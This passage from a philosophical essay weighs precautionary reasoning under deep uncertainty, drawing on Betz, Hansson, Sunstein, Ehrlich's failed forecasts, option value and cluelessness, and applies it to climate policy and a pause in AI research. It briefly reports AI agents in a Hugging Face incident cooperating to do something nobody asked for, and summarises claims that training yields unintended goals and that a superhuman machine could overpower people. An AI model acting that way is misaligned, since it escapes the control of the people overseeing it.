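| Yudkowsky and Soares | Training won't produce the goals engineers want, and a superhuman machine would defeat us | What it would want and how it would win | No. Misbehaviour counts for much more than good behaviour |
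| Alexander | Ignorance about AI doesn't make it safe | Whether AI will kill everyone | Mostly, though he doesn't derive his 33% |
| Cowen | Nobody can stop the change, and AI will do more good than harm | AI's long-term effects | No. He is agnostic about extinction but not about benefits |

Everyone in the table claims to know something, so nobody relies on ignorance alone. Scientists have thoroughly tested the claims about carbon dioxide and infections. The claims of Jonas and of Yudkowsky and Soares cover much more and are much harder to test.

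Optimists apply uneven standards too. Hansson (2004), in *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, described this in the debate over nanotechnology, the engineering of extremely small devices. Enthusiasts promised cheap solar energy and cures for major diseases, while critics feared machines that would copy themselves and replace us. Each side recognized the uncertainty of the other's predictions but played down the uncertainty of its own.

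### Possible, impossible and not yet ruled out

When people say a disaster "may" happen, they can mean that somebody has shown it to be possible or only that nobody has shown it to be impossible. If I find a window open, I have shown that a burglar could have got in. If I haven't checked the windows, I can't rule a burglar out, but I have no evidence that he could have got in.

The German philosopher Gregor Betz built a theory of forecasting on this difference. In *Accounting for Possibilities in Decision Making* (2016), he writes that scientists verify a possibility when they show that it is consistent with what we know, and falsify it when they show that it is not. A verified possibility may still never happen. For many outcomes, nobody has been able to show either consistency or inconsistency.

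Ignoring that last group is a mistake. *Fallacies in Scenario Reasoning* (Betz 2016) gives the example of the IPCC's 2001 report, which took its range for future sea levels entirely from climate models. The models left out an important cause, the melting of the polar ice sheets. A reader who took the top of the range as the worst case would have assumed that a larger rise was impossible just because the models didn't produce one.

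The opposite policy is to plan for everything that nobody has ruled out. Betz argued in *What range of future scenarios should climate policy be based on?* (2009) that if scientists can't find a firm upper limit on warming, governments should cut emissions more drastically. This is convincing for the climate because we already know that emissions raise the temperature. But it fails as a general policy, since nobody has ruled out Manson's story in which emission cuts lead to nuclear war. Betz therefore recommended in *What's the worst case?* (2010) that different kinds of possibility be reported separately. A scientist might tell a minister that one rise in sea level is consistent with everything we know, that a larger one is not ruled out, and that a still larger one is impossible.

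When we know very little about something, almost any story about it is consistent with what we know. For example, what little we know about superhuman AI is consistent with both human extinction and a golden age. So the less we know, the easier it can be to show that an outcome is possible, and showing this may be poor support for a warning.

Betz also criticises the LHC's safety review because the physicists refuted every account they could find of how a black hole might consume the Earth, but there might be one that nobody has thought of. This is a fair objection to any argument that works through a list of dangers. It is weaker against the evidence from cosmic rays, because if natural collisions have the same effects as the collider's, their harmlessness is evidence against unimagined dangers too.

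### Hansson's tests for mere possibilities

Hansson studied how people argue from possibility alone. In a mere possibility argument, someone concludes that nobody should take an action because it could lead to a terrible result. Optimists use the same form when they argue that we should develop a technology because it could lead to a wonderful result.

Such arguments are sometimes good. In one of Hansson's examples, a visitor to an arms factory puts a newly finished pistol to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun. Somebody tells him not to, because it might be loaded. He should obviously put it down, even though there is no particular reason to think it is loaded.

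Hansson proposes two tests to separate cases like this from fantasies. The first is to look for an opposite effect of the same action that is at least as plausible and important. Insect-sized flying robots might be used as weapons, but armies might also use them to gather intelligence, which could prevent wars. The second is to ask whether the bad result is just as plausible without the action. Critics of nanotechnology feared that the rich would benefit first and the poor would fall further behind. The same is true of almost any useful technology, including any that would receive the money instead.

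The warning about the pistol passes both tests. Pulling the trigger can't bring the visitor any benefit comparable to the harm of being shot, and he won't shoot himself if he puts the pistol down. A warning about AI that rests on possibility alone does much worse, because AI might also prevent a catastrophe, and humanity might die out without it. Betz considers such symmetry arguments weak and preliminary, since better information will make them obsolete. That seems right about both the warning about AI and the reply that AI might prevent a catastrophe.

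Some dangers are so vague that nobody can name the harm. Hansson (2005), in *The Epistemology of Technological Risk*, imagines a genetically altered earthworm that aerates the soil better than the common one and would eventually replace it. Biologists have answered every specific worry about it. He thinks somebody could still reasonably refuse to release it because there may be effects that nobody has thought of. He gives four criteria for taking such worries seriously:

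- **Asymmetry.** There is more uncertainty about acting than about not acting. Building a bridge between Sweden and Denmark might somehow cause a nuclear war, but so might not building it. Releasing the worm is much more uncertain than leaving the soil alone.
- **Novelty.** Unknown dangers come mainly from things nobody has tried, such as a new substance in the upper atmosphere.
- **No limits in space or time.** A harm that can't spread far or last long is less urgent.
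- **Interference with a complex system in balance.** An ecosystem is the obvious example.

The worm meets all four, and the worry has a basis in fact. European earthworms have spread into North American forests that had no earthworms, where they eat the layer of dead leaves in which many plants and animals live.

Hansson does not claim that the criteria are exact, and one of his examples shows that they can mislead badly. In 1969 the journal *Nature* printed a letter warning chemists not to make polywater, a supposed new form of water that might convert all the ordinary water on Earth and end life. The supposed danger was novel, had no limits, threatened every living system, and came only from making polywater. Polywater turned out not to exist, and Hansson points out that if chemists had obeyed the warning, nobody would have repeated the experiments and we might still not know this.

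We can therefore use the criteria to decide which fears to investigate first, but not to establish which are true. Hansson (2011), in *Coping with the unpredictable effects of future technologies*, places them fourth in a five-step procedure, after a search for arguments on both sides, a scientific evaluation and the symmetry tests. The scientific evaluation needn't be dangerous. For example, people in 1969 could have reasoned that if polywater formed easily and converted ordinary water into polywater, the oceans would probably have turned into it long ago.

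### Mechanisms and early signs

The best support for a forecast of something new is a mechanism whose steps people have already tested. We can even use such a mechanism to infer effects too small to measure. Hansson (2004) observes in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* that if we pour a little hot water into a lake, we can't detect the change, but we know from physics that the lake is warmer. Someone who distrusts prediction can accept this because it is a conditional claim about cause and effect.

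Ozone depletion shows that a mechanism can be a good guide even when detailed forecasts fail. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorofluorocarbons, gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would release chlorine high in the atmosphere and destroy ozone, which protects life from ultraviolet light. Models predicted a slow, modest loss. In May 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone above their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third. Nobody had predicted this ozone hole, because the models left out reactions on the surface of ice clouds.

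Governments had signed the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer that March, before the report appeared. *Justifying the Precautionary Principle as a political principle* (Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar, 2023) identifies the convention as the first international text to mention the precautionary principle explicitly. The case for the convention then came mostly from chemistry. But it contained no binding cuts, and governments agreed to those only in 1987, after the discovery of the hole.

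A mechanism supports a forecast only as far as its steps have been tested. We know that carbon dioxide warms the planet, but we know much less about how extreme warming would lead to the collapse of civilisation. With strangelets, even the first step was speculative. For superhuman AI, researchers have seen training produce goals that nobody intended, but they have not seen a machine overpower a society in pursuit of such a goal.

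Early signs help to fill such gaps. People who distrust prediction can readily accept them, because somebody has observed them, but inferring a large event from a small one takes a further argument. When the coronavirus had infected 830 people, scientists already knew how infections multiply. The attack on Hugging Face shows that AI agents can cooperate to do something nobody asked for, but we don't have a similar law for working out whether, or how often, such incidents would grow into a loss of control.

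A lack of early signs is reassuring only if we would have noticed them. In another of Hansson's examples, a chemical raises the chance of lung cancer among 1,000 people from 10% to 10.5%. That means about five extra cases, but chance alone could easily move the total by ten in either direction, so a study of these people couldn't reveal the harm. He calculates that even the most sensitive studies may miss a chemical that kills one in a hundred people exposed to it.

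### Analogies and experts

Analogies are easy to find, but it is hard to check whether they hold. The forum post *Memetic Judo #1* illustrates the difficulty. Replying to people who dismiss AI warnings because earlier prophets of doom were wrong, it argues that assuming things will stay as they are is unreliable, citing the collapse in the number of horses and mules in America. It then borrows an analogy from the AI campaigner Connor Leahy: a sword can do more damage than a club, gunpowder more than a sword, and nuclear weapons more than gunpowder, so the "blast radius" of our technology will eventually cover the Earth.

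But this too extends a trend into the future, which the post has just told sceptics not to do. The trend is real for weapons, but whether it extends to AI depends on whether AI resembles a bomb in the relevant way, which we can't judge without understanding AI. An analogy can suggest a mechanism to investigate, but somebody who strongly distrusts prediction should give it little weight by itself.

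Expert judgement is also unreliable when experts have had no chance to learn from their mistakes. Betz calls accepting an expert's probability without evidence that she is good at that kind of question the "guru fallacy". He cites interviews in which climate scientists estimated the chance that a major system of ocean currents would shut down. Some of their answers broke the basic rules of probability. Even so, experts know which mechanisms are real, and we can ask them to explain one and check the explanation.

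Counting models doesn't solve the problem either. Betz argues that if 30 out of 100 models show an outcome, its probability isn't therefore 30%, because nobody picked the models at random from all the possible ones. Weitzman came close to this mistake when he averaged 22 studies of climate sensitivity. In *Against possibilist interpretations of climate models* (2023), the philosopher Corey Dethier argues that Betz and others go too far in replacing probabilities with possibilities, and that models sometimes do give us evidence about probabilities. They probably do when researchers can compare them with many observations, but researchers can rarely do this for extreme outcomes.

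Hansson writes that, for the public, the chance that the experts are wrong may be the largest part of a risk. Ord and colleagues made a similar argument about the LHC. The same doubt applies to experts who say a disaster is almost certain.

### More ways to fail than to work

Some people think they can forecast trouble without identifying a mechanism, because a complex system has far more ways to fail than to work. Jonas used this argument against large technological changes, and Hansson supports part of it. In the 1970s and 1980s, engineers tried to calculate the total risk of a nuclear reactor by listing every chain of events that might lead to an accident. Hansson says this can't be done, because accidents can happen in more ways than anyone can foresee. The lists are still useful for finding weak points.

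So someone who distrusts prediction can still accept this argument, and their distrust even strengthens it. But it supports only the forecast that something will go wrong, not that it will be catastrophic. A car can break down in thousands of ways, few of which kill anybody. Counting the ways to fail also doesn't show how likely each one is, and counting a machine's possible goals has the same weakness.

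Ecologists have some evidence about what happens when people disturb complex systems. Mark Williamson proposed a rough "tens rule", on which about one in ten introduced species establishes itself in the wild and about one in ten of those becomes a pest, so about one introduction in a hundred causes serious trouble. Later studies found much higher rates for some groups, especially vertebrates. Even at the original rate, a government that allows thousands of introductions should expect several disasters, though a single introduction might do no serious harm. The argument from complexity can't support a forecast that life on Earth will end without a reason to think that the damage couldn't be contained.

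### The record of failed prophecies

Critics often answer a warning by pointing out that earlier predictions of catastrophe were wrong. They most often cite the Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich, who wrote in *The Population Bomb* (1968) that the battle to feed humanity was over and that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. Famines killed a few million people in that decade, far fewer than he predicted. India's wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to about 20 million in 1970, largely because farmers planted new high-yielding varieties.

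Ehrlich had a mechanism, since people need food and their numbers were growing fast. But his forecast also required food production to fall behind, and he was wrong about that in the same way as Malthus. He and his wife Anne later defended the book as a warning that had helped, which is hard to accept because he had said that no emergency programme begun at the time could prevent the famines.

In 1980 the economist Julian Simon challenged Ehrlich to bet on whether raw materials would become scarcer. Ehrlich and two colleagues, including John Harte, whose work on greenhouse gases Weitzman later used, chose $200 worth each of copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten at that year's prices. If the same quantities cost more in 1990, after adjusting for inflation, Simon would pay them the difference. If they cost less, Ehrlich and his colleagues would pay him. The world's population grew by more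 than 800 million over the decade, but all five metals became cheaper in real terms. Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

The wager is famous partly because both men agreed beforehand what would count as being wrong, which few people in these disputes do. But it proves less than Simon's admirers often claim. The economists Katherine Kiel, Victor Matheson and Kevin Golembiewski later examined other ten-year periods since 1900 and found that Ehrlich would have won more than half of them. Metal prices over ten years depend heavily on booms and recessions, and a rise in the price of tin would not have shown that civilisation was in danger. The famines Ehrlich predicted didn't happen, and that is much better evidence against him than metal prices are.

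We can use such failures against someone else's warning only if we have reason to think the two warnings share a weakness. Ehrlich's record is a reason to be careful when a forecaster assumes that nobody will find a remedy, but we can learn very little from it about whether chlorine destroys ozone.

Defenders of catastrophic warnings also reply, as in *Memetic Judo #1*, that nobody would be left to record a correct prediction of extinction. The failure of every earlier extinction prediction is therefore weak evidence against a new one, for the same reason that the Earth's long survival is weak evidence of safety.

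The reply is correct about extinction, but it doesn't excuse failed forecasts of lesser disasters. If hundreds of millions of people had starved in the 1970s, billions would have survived to say that Ehrlich was right. Suppose we think a forecaster is equally likely to be good, so that half of his predicted disasters happen, or bad, so that only one in twenty does. If he makes five independent predictions of disasters that people would survive, and none happens, the probability that he is good falls to

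0.5⁵ / (0.5⁵ + 0.95⁵) ≈ 4%.

If all five of the forecaster's predictions depended on the same mistake about harvests, they are closer to one failure than to five and should count less against him. Warnings that people heeded should also count less against him if there is independent evidence that the danger was real.

Will Petillo, who contributed a section to *Memetic Judo #1*, thinks that warnings of catastrophe have a better record if we count only those that many relevant experts supported. He lists four from memory. He calls Malthus's wrong, though hardly a prediction of doom, and counts those about ozone, climate change and nuclear war as true threats that people have averted, at least so far. The list is too short and informal to give a success rate, and "true but averted" is a generous category. The ozone warning fits that category because scientists measured both the damage and its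 cause. Nuclear weapons can destroy cities, but we don't know how likely a nuclear war was or what prevented it.

A forecaster who predicts only extinction can never build up a record, good or bad. To earn trust, he has to use his theory to predict smaller events that people will survive, and say in advance which results would count against the theory.

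## Choosing when action and restraint could both be catastrophic

A forecaster with an excellent record might convince us that a technology could end in catastrophe. We would still have to ask whether doing without it could too, and which is more likely. If we have no more reason to expect disaster from acting than from holding back, the forecast gives us no reason for caution.

### Why strong precaution forbids everything

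Neil Manson told his story about emission cuts, depression and nuclear war in a 2002 article on how to formulate the precautionary principle. Turner and Hartzell (2004), in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, explain the argument that the story is part of. Manson noticed that every version of the principle has three parts: a kind of damage, a standard of knowledge about what causes it, and a remedy. For instance, a government might decide that farmers must stop using a pesticide if laboratory tests suggest that it kills bees. Anyone can make a new version by changing one part.

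What Manson calls the catastrophe principle combines the worst damage with the weakest standard of knowledge. If it is merely possible that an activity will cause a catastrophe, we must apply the remedy. But it is also possible that the remedy will cause one, as the emission cuts do in his story, so by the same principle we must not apply it.

Manson's objection has the same form as the many-gods objection to Pascal's wager, which is that another god might punish believers. In *A Prudential Argument for Precaution under Uncertainty and High Risk*, Haller uses reasoning like Pascal's to defend precaution against catastrophes that uncertain models predict, hoping to persuade people who aren't moved by ethical arguments. To answer the objection, he needs a reason to think the precautions are less likely to end in catastrophe than the activity they are meant to restrict.

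*Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003), makes a similar complaint about much smaller dangers. Sunstein accepts weak versions of the principle but argues that the strong version "forbids all courses of action, including inaction". Under the strong version, a government must regulate whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high.

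For example, a health ministry that demands years of testing before approving a drug protects patients from side effects, but some patients die waiting for a drug that would have saved them. Sunstein also describes an American dispute about lowering the limit for arsenic in drinking water from 50 parts per billion to 10. In the worst case, the old limit was killing more than a hundred people a year. But the head of the Environmental Protection Agency said that the cost of removing arsenic had already forced some water companies to close, and that their customers had dug wells whose water contained even more arsenic.

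Sunstein thinks people miss such conflicts because they look at only some of the dangers. They mind losing something more than failing to gain it, so the patients a new drug might harm trouble them more than the patients it might save. They also tend to believe that nature is benign and to fear dangers that come easily to mind. If he is right, many people who find strong precaution a clear guide have unknowingly chosen which dangers to consider.

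The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy says Sunstein attacks a straw man version of the precautionary principle. Following the economist Alan Randall, it says his argument tacitly assumes that any risk triggers the principle and that the risks of acting and not acting are usually about equal. Most versions of the principle, however, mention only serious threats. The encyclopedia also cites a collection of case studies in which the two risks were far from equal. But the collection is about governments that reacted too slowly to hazards such as asbestos. A collection of needless bans would give the opposite impression, so we can't tell from these cases how often the two risks are about equal.

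Sachs, a law professor at Richmond, replies that strong precaution already works in parts of American law. He wants to require chemical manufacturers to show that their products pose no significant risk. This rule is reasonable for most chemicals, because people can usually manage without one while its manufacturer tests it. It is harder to defend when doing without the product might itself be catastrophic.

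### The arithmetic of two dangers

Suppose that going ahead with a project gains 10 units of whatever we value, and that a catastrophe would cost 1,000,000. With *p* and *q* again standing for the chances of catastrophe if we proceed and if we refrain, proceeding is better than refraining by

10 − (*p* − *q*) × 1,000,000.

If we know only that *p* and *q* are each between 0 and 1%, the result could be anything from −9,990 (when *p* is 1% and *q* is 0) to +10,010 (when *p* is 0 and *q* is 1%). Nearly all of this range comes from our ignorance about the two dangers. The 10 units, which may be the only part anyone has measured, barely affect the result.

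Now suppose evidence shows that *p* exceeds *q* by at least 0.01 percentage points, or one in 10,000. The result is then at most −90, so we should refrain, even though we still don't know whether either chance is close to 0 or close to 1%. A driver about to cross a mountain pass may be in a similar position. She has no idea how icy the road is, so her chance of a fatal accident might be one in a million or one in a thousand. More ice raises the risk with both winter and summer tyres, but the risk is always higher with summer tyres. She can therefore be sure which risk is larger without knowing either.

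A warner has to show that *p* exceeds *q* by enough to outweigh the gain from proceeding. If the difference is only one in a million, the extra expected loss is 1 and the gain is 10, so we should proceed. The loss and gain are equal when the difference is one in 100,000. The worse the catastrophe is compared with the gain, the smaller the difference he needs to show.

Averaging over the possible values of *p* and *q* doesn't get around our ignorance, because the result depends on exactly where we end each range. If we spread our confidence evenly over both ranges, *p* and *q* each average 0.5%. The dangers cancel, and proceeding is better by 10. So someone who thinks the two dangers are equal should ignore them and choose whichever option has the better ordinary results. But if we end the range for *q* at 0.9% instead of 1%, its average falls to 0.45% and proceeding is worse by 490. We know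 too little to say which endpoint is right.

Beyleveld and Brownsword argue in *Emerging Technologies, Extreme Uncertainty, and the Principle of Rational Precautionary Reasoning* that precaution can be rational even if a regulator knows only that the probability of harm is somewhere between 0 and 1. She should compare the harm she fears with the benefit she would give up, and act to prevent the harm if it is worse. This is sensible for a food additive that might poison people and whose only benefit is a smoother sauce. But if the harm would be catastrophic and going ahead might also prevent a catastrophe, she has to decide which catastrophe is more likely without knowing the probabilities.

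### Choosing the best worst case

Under maximin, a rule from decision theory for choosing without probabilities, we pick the option whose worst result is least bad. This is much too cautious as a general rule. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one option yields a value of 7 or 6, depending on circumstances, and the other yields 15 or 5. Under maximin we would pick the first because 6 is better than 5, even if we were 99% sure of the better circumstances, which would make the average values 6.99 and 14.9.

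Stephen Gardiner therefore uses maximin only in cases that meet four conditions, drawing on the work of John Rawls:

- We can't know how likely the outcomes are, or our estimates are extremely unreliable.
- We care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The options we would reject have unacceptable outcomes.
- The outcomes are realistic, so that only credible threats count.

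Under these conditions, maximin seems a good rule when the worst that caution can bring is wasted effort. The philosopher Catriona McKinnon describes climate policy this way. If we cut emissions unnecessarily, we have wasted money that could have done good elsewhere. If we don't cut them and the worst happens, survival on Earth becomes very difficult or impossible. Someone could object that cutting emissions could also lead to Manson's nuclear war, which would be much worse than wasted money. Gardiner can answer that such a war isn't a credible threat.

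The rule is much less useful when both acting and refraining could credibly lead to catastrophe. In the worked example, maximin without Gardiner's conditions favors proceeding, because the worst result of proceeding is −999,990 and the worst result of refraining is −1,000,000. The difference is the 10 units we would gain before the catastrophe, and it would be absurd to decide a question about humanity's survival on that basis. Gardiner's conditions rule out using maximin here, since neither option guarantees an acceptable minimum, but they leave us with no rule for choosing.

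Some theorists prefer minimax regret. Regret is how much better another choice would have turned out, and the rule is to choose the option whose greatest possible regret is smallest. In Hansson's example of the dying lake, suppose the lake's death counts as −12 and the harm that iron acetate does to land animals as −5. If people add the iron and it makes no difference to the lake, they end up with −17 instead of −12, a regret of 5. If they leave the lake alone and the iron would have saved it, they end up with −12 instead of −5, a regret of 7. Minimax regret therefore favours adding the iron, while maximin favours leaving the lake alone. Neither rule needs probabilities, but they conflict here, so we would need some further reason to prefer one of them.

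### Steel's test of consistency

Daniel Steel, a philosopher of science, builds an answer to Sunstein into the precautionary principle. In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2014), he requires precautions to be proportional, meaning consistent and efficient. A precaution is consistent if the version of the principle that justifies it doesn't also forbid it. Efficiency means preferring the less costly of the precautions that pass this test.

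Suppose a government wants to cut emissions with a carbon tax. If it justifies the tax by the mere possibility of catastrophe, it fails the consistency test, because the tax might lead to nuclear war and the same reasoning would therefore forbid it. The government can avoid this problem by acting only on catastrophes for which scientists can describe a plausible mechanism, which includes extreme warming but excludes the nuclear war in Manson's example. The tax may slow economic growth, but slower growth isn't a catastrophe, so the government can consistently impose it. It also has a reason, on grounds of efficiency, to prefer the tax to a ban on private cars if both would cut emissions equally and the ban would cost more.

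*Precautionary Principle* (Munthe, 2020) concludes that Sunstein's objection rules out only some versions of the principle. Munthe holds that any sound version must avoid paradox. He also thinks we have to weigh the moral harm of too little precaution against the drawbacks of precaution itself, since any measure against a risk has drawbacks and creates risks of its own.

This seems the right response to Sunstein, but consistency isn't enough, because two consistent standards can recommend opposite things. A country might be choosing between nuclear reactors and coal. If it acts only on threats to the whole planet, it can reject coal because of global warming and accept the reactors. If it acts only on sudden accidents that could make a region uninhabitable, it can reject the reactors and accept coal. A minister who already knows what she wants to build can pick the standard that suits her,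 so we also need a reason for the standard we choose.

Turner and Hartzell point out that the more evidence we demand before we count something as a threat, the fewer uncertain cases the precautionary principle covers, although uncertainty was the reason for having it. A very low standard also causes trouble. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* notes that unless a principle makes some exception for small risks, any increase in the risk of catastrophe, however tiny, could outweigh any benefit. It then offers a proof that two kinds of exception each violate a condition that a good rule for choosing between risky policies should meet.

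Sometimes both options could plausibly lead to catastrophe, as with the virus laboratory that might either cause a pandemic or help to stop one. If we must act to prevent any catastrophe that has a plausible mechanism, we must both close the laboratory and keep it open. By Steel's test, we can't use that version of the principle, but we still have to decide whether to close the laboratory.

### Keeping options open

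If we can't tell which choice is more dangerous, it seems sensible to make the one we can reverse. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) discusses at length a 1974 article in which the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made this idea precise. Arrow and Fisher imagined authorities deciding whether to open a virgin redwood forest to loggers. Preserving the forest is the reversible choice, because the authorities can still have it felled later but can't get it back once it's gone.

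Suppose the timber is worth 100. As wilderness, the forest is equally likely to be worth 20 or 160, and surveyors will find out which within a few years. The average is 90, so authorities who had to decide today for good should let the loggers in. But if they wait, they can keep the forest if it turns out to be worth 160 and sell the timber if it doesn't. On average they then get

(160 + 100) / 2 = 130.

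Waiting is worth 30 more than logging at once, even though the authorities have learned nothing new yet and may well end up logging. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value". Fisher later wrote that it should be counted only if we are uncertain about future costs and benefits, we expect to learn more over time, and at least one of the choices is irreversible.

Someone who distrusts prediction can accept this argument, because it doesn't require a forecast of what the surveyors will find. The American judge Richard Posner applied it to the climate. He argued that modest emission cuts now would give governments the option to slow or stop warming later at a lower cost.

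Sunstein objects that precaution may be irreversible too. A country that closes its coal plants can't get its money back if warming turns out to be mild, and if it builds reactors instead, it takes on a different risk of irreversible harm. Some economists have concluded from the same theory of options that governments should spend less on cutting emissions until they know more. Sunstein thinks the losses from warming are serious enough to justify the spending, but he bases this on his own judgment of how large and how likely the losses on each side are, which the theory doesn't provide.

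A small change to the forest example removes the advantage of waiting. Suppose there is a one in four chance that a fire will destroy the forest, including the timber, before the surveyors finish. Waiting is then worth only 0.75 × 130 = 97.5, so the authorities should log at once.

Human extinction is the extreme case of an irreversible loss because it ends every other option. So option value strongly favours caution if the worst that caution can do is waste money, but not if delay could also end in extinction. A world that puts off building a rocket to deflect an asteroid keeps its money and its freedom to choose only until the asteroid arrives. Munthe stresses that we can always delay a decision to gather better information, but that delay also affects how much we sacrifice for precaution. How long to wait is partly an ethical question, and he thinks existing theories of ethics and decision-making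 have trouble answering it.

### Effects that nobody can foresee

So far *p* and *q* have been the chances of a single catastrophe. But our actions also have effects we can't foresee, and over centuries these may be much larger than the ones we can. Philosophers call it "cluelessness" when such effects leave us unable to tell which of two acts has better consequences overall.

In a 2000 article, James Lenman imagined a bandit called Richard who raids a village in what is now southern Germany around 100 BC. On a whim, Richard spares a pregnant woman, who turns out to be a distant ancestor of Adolf Hitler. Richard could not have known this. Even now, we cannot tell whether her death would have made the world better, since she may have had thousands of other descendants, and the people who took their place might have done something worse. Lenman used the example against consequentialism, the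 view that whether an act is right depends only on its consequences. If that view were correct, he argued, we would have hardly any idea which acts are right.

Hilary Greaves replied in "Cluelessness" (2016) that many cases of this kind are harmless. Suppose you help an old woman across a road and hold up some drivers for a few seconds. That changes when they get home and, eventually, which children people conceive. One of those children might become a tyrant, but so might one of the different children people would conceive if you walked past. For each way helping could lead to disaster, there is a matching way walking past could, and you have no more reason to expect one than the other. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and thinks you can ignore the unforeseeable effects and help the woman.

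She thinks other cases are harder. Donors can foresee that a charity handing out mosquito nets will save children from malaria, but the nets also affect how many people will live in the country later. A larger population might put more pressure on farmland, but parents who expect their children to survive might have fewer of them, and healthier adults might make the country richer. These arguments aren't symmetrical, because each rests on different evidence, and nobody knows how to weigh one against another. In such cases of complex cluelessness, the donor can't simply disregard the unforeseen effects.

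Andreas Mogensen examined what follows from this in "Maximal Cluelessness" (2021). He represented a person's uncertainty by a range of probabilities and considered a rule called maximality, which lets us choose an option unless another option is better for every set of probabilities in the range. In the worked example, the result runs from −9,990 to +10,010, so neither option is better throughout and we may choose either. Mogensen's example compares a charity that gives out mosquito nets with one that grants wishes to seriously ill children. If we care about effects on the distant future, he argues, we may be unable to say that the nets are the better choice. He presents this as a problem for decision theory and doesn't advise anyone to stop buying nets.

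Under maximality, a warner who can't show that *p* exceeds *q* has no ground for telling an inventor to stop, but the inventor also has no ground for saying that stopping would be a mistake.

Anthony DiGiovanni argued in a series of essays in 2025 that our position is worse than a range of probabilities suggests, because we haven't thought of many of the possible outcomes. Refrigerators in the early twentieth century used toxic gases, and leaks sometimes killed people. Around 1930 manufacturers began switching to chlorofluorocarbons, which don't burn and are much less poisonous. They couldn't have given even a vague probability to the destruction of the ozone layer, because chemists didn't think of that danger until the 1970s. DiGiovanni thinks that anyone who wants the best outcome for everybody, at all times, is in much the same position about almost every choice. He concludes that such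 a person has no good reason to think one action better overall than another.

The argument is strong against someone who has that aim. But most people who ask whether a technology is dangerous are asking only whether it will kill them or their children. A doctor who treats a girl for meningitis has no idea what the girl's descendants will do in the year 3000, but she knows that antibiotics will probably save her patient. Similarly, we may be clueless about a policy's total effects and still know that it makes a catastrophe this century less likely. Someone who thinks the distant future matters as much as the present can't rely on this reply. He has to show that preventing extinction would have good results over millions of years, and DiGiovanni's argument applies to that claim too.

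### When unforeseen effects cancel

We can treat the unforeseen effects of two acts as cancelling, even if they aren't actually equal, when our evidence would look the same with the acts swapped. Similarly, even if only one of two sealed boxes contains a prize, we have no reason to prefer either until somebody opens them.

The old woman at the roadside is such a case, since nothing we know about tyrants favours helping her or walking past. The choice of refrigerants was different, because a manufacturer in 1930 had conflicting reasons that didn't cancel out. A new gas that stays in the air for decades meets some of Hansson's criteria for taking unknown dangers seriously, so he had some reason to expect more unpleasant surprises from the new gases than from the old ones. But he also knew that the old ones were killing people.

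We can test whether someone considers two options equally good or can't compare them by adding a small benefit to one. If two sealed boxes are equally likely to hold the prize, a free pen with the left-hand box is a good enough reason to take it. But someone who can't decide whether to become a surgeon or a composer probably won't make up her mind because a hospital offers her an extra $100 a year, since she doesn't know how to compare the two careers. Similarly, if a minister can't say whether it is more dangerous to allow a technology or to ban it, and a slightly better economic forecast for one option wouldn't settle the matter for her, she doesn't think the dangers are equal. She therefore can't ignore them and decide on the economic forecast alone.

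Rendall doubts that unforeseen effects ever cancel exactly. Television signals might attract hostile visitors from space, but the visitors could also save the Earth from some other threat, and he thinks it unlikely that the two chances are precisely equal. Since he lets decisions rest on hunches when there is nothing better, he asks whether a slight suspicion that the visitors would be hostile should decide whether to broadcast *The Simpsons*. He doesn't dismiss the question, though it seems absurd, and points out that it was reasonable to consider whether the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere, even if the chance was only about three in a million.

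But physicists could study the risk of a burning atmosphere, because they knew which reactions might cause one and could calculate whether those reactions would spread. A hunch about aliens is far less stable. If I think hostile visitors are more likely than helpful ones by one in a billion, that amounts to eight expected deaths among the eight billion people alive. A film about friendly aliens might reverse my hunch, and stopping the broadcasts would then lead to eight expected deaths. When a comparison changes this easily, and no investigation could make it firmer, it seems better to treat the two effects as cancelling and decide by what we can foresee.

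### Emission cuts and a pause in AI

Emission cuts are a fairly easy case. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the cuts cause a worldwide depression, and a one in 1,000 chance that the depression then leads to nuclear war. Manson's story then has a one in 100,000 chance of happening. By Weitzman's fat-tailed estimates, the chance of at least 10°C of warming is about 2.4 percentage points higher at 700 parts per million than at 500. Even a hundredth of that difference is about 24 in 100,000. Extreme warming could also cause depressions and wars, so not cutting emissions carries some of the same danger as Manson's story. My odds for his story are guesses, but they would have to be far too low to change which choice is more dangerous. It is harder to decide how quickly to cut emissions and how much to spend on it.

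A pause in AI research is much harder to judge. It might give engineers time to learn how to control their systems, but it might also let less careful developers catch up, or delay a discovery that would have prevented some other disaster. There are reasons to expect each of these effects, and the reasons aren't symmetrical. This is complex cluelessness, at least for anyone who isn't already convinced by one side. They can't defend a pause by pointing out how terrible extinction would be, because the same stakes could support going faster.

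She can still look for a precaution that is less likely to backfire. Turner and Hartzell distinguish between giving up an activity, making it less likely to cause harm, reducing the harm, and preparing to repair it afterwards. If one company gives up building advanced AI, its rivals may simply overtake it. If all the leading companies stop under an agreement that inspectors can enforce, that danger is much smaller, though governments might abuse the powers needed to enforce it. Testing each system before release might delay it by only a few weeks, so people would lose few of the benefits, and the tests might show whether a longer delay is worthwhile. *q* differs for each of these measures, and it is easier to look for evidence about how one of them might go wrong than about whether caution is safer in general.
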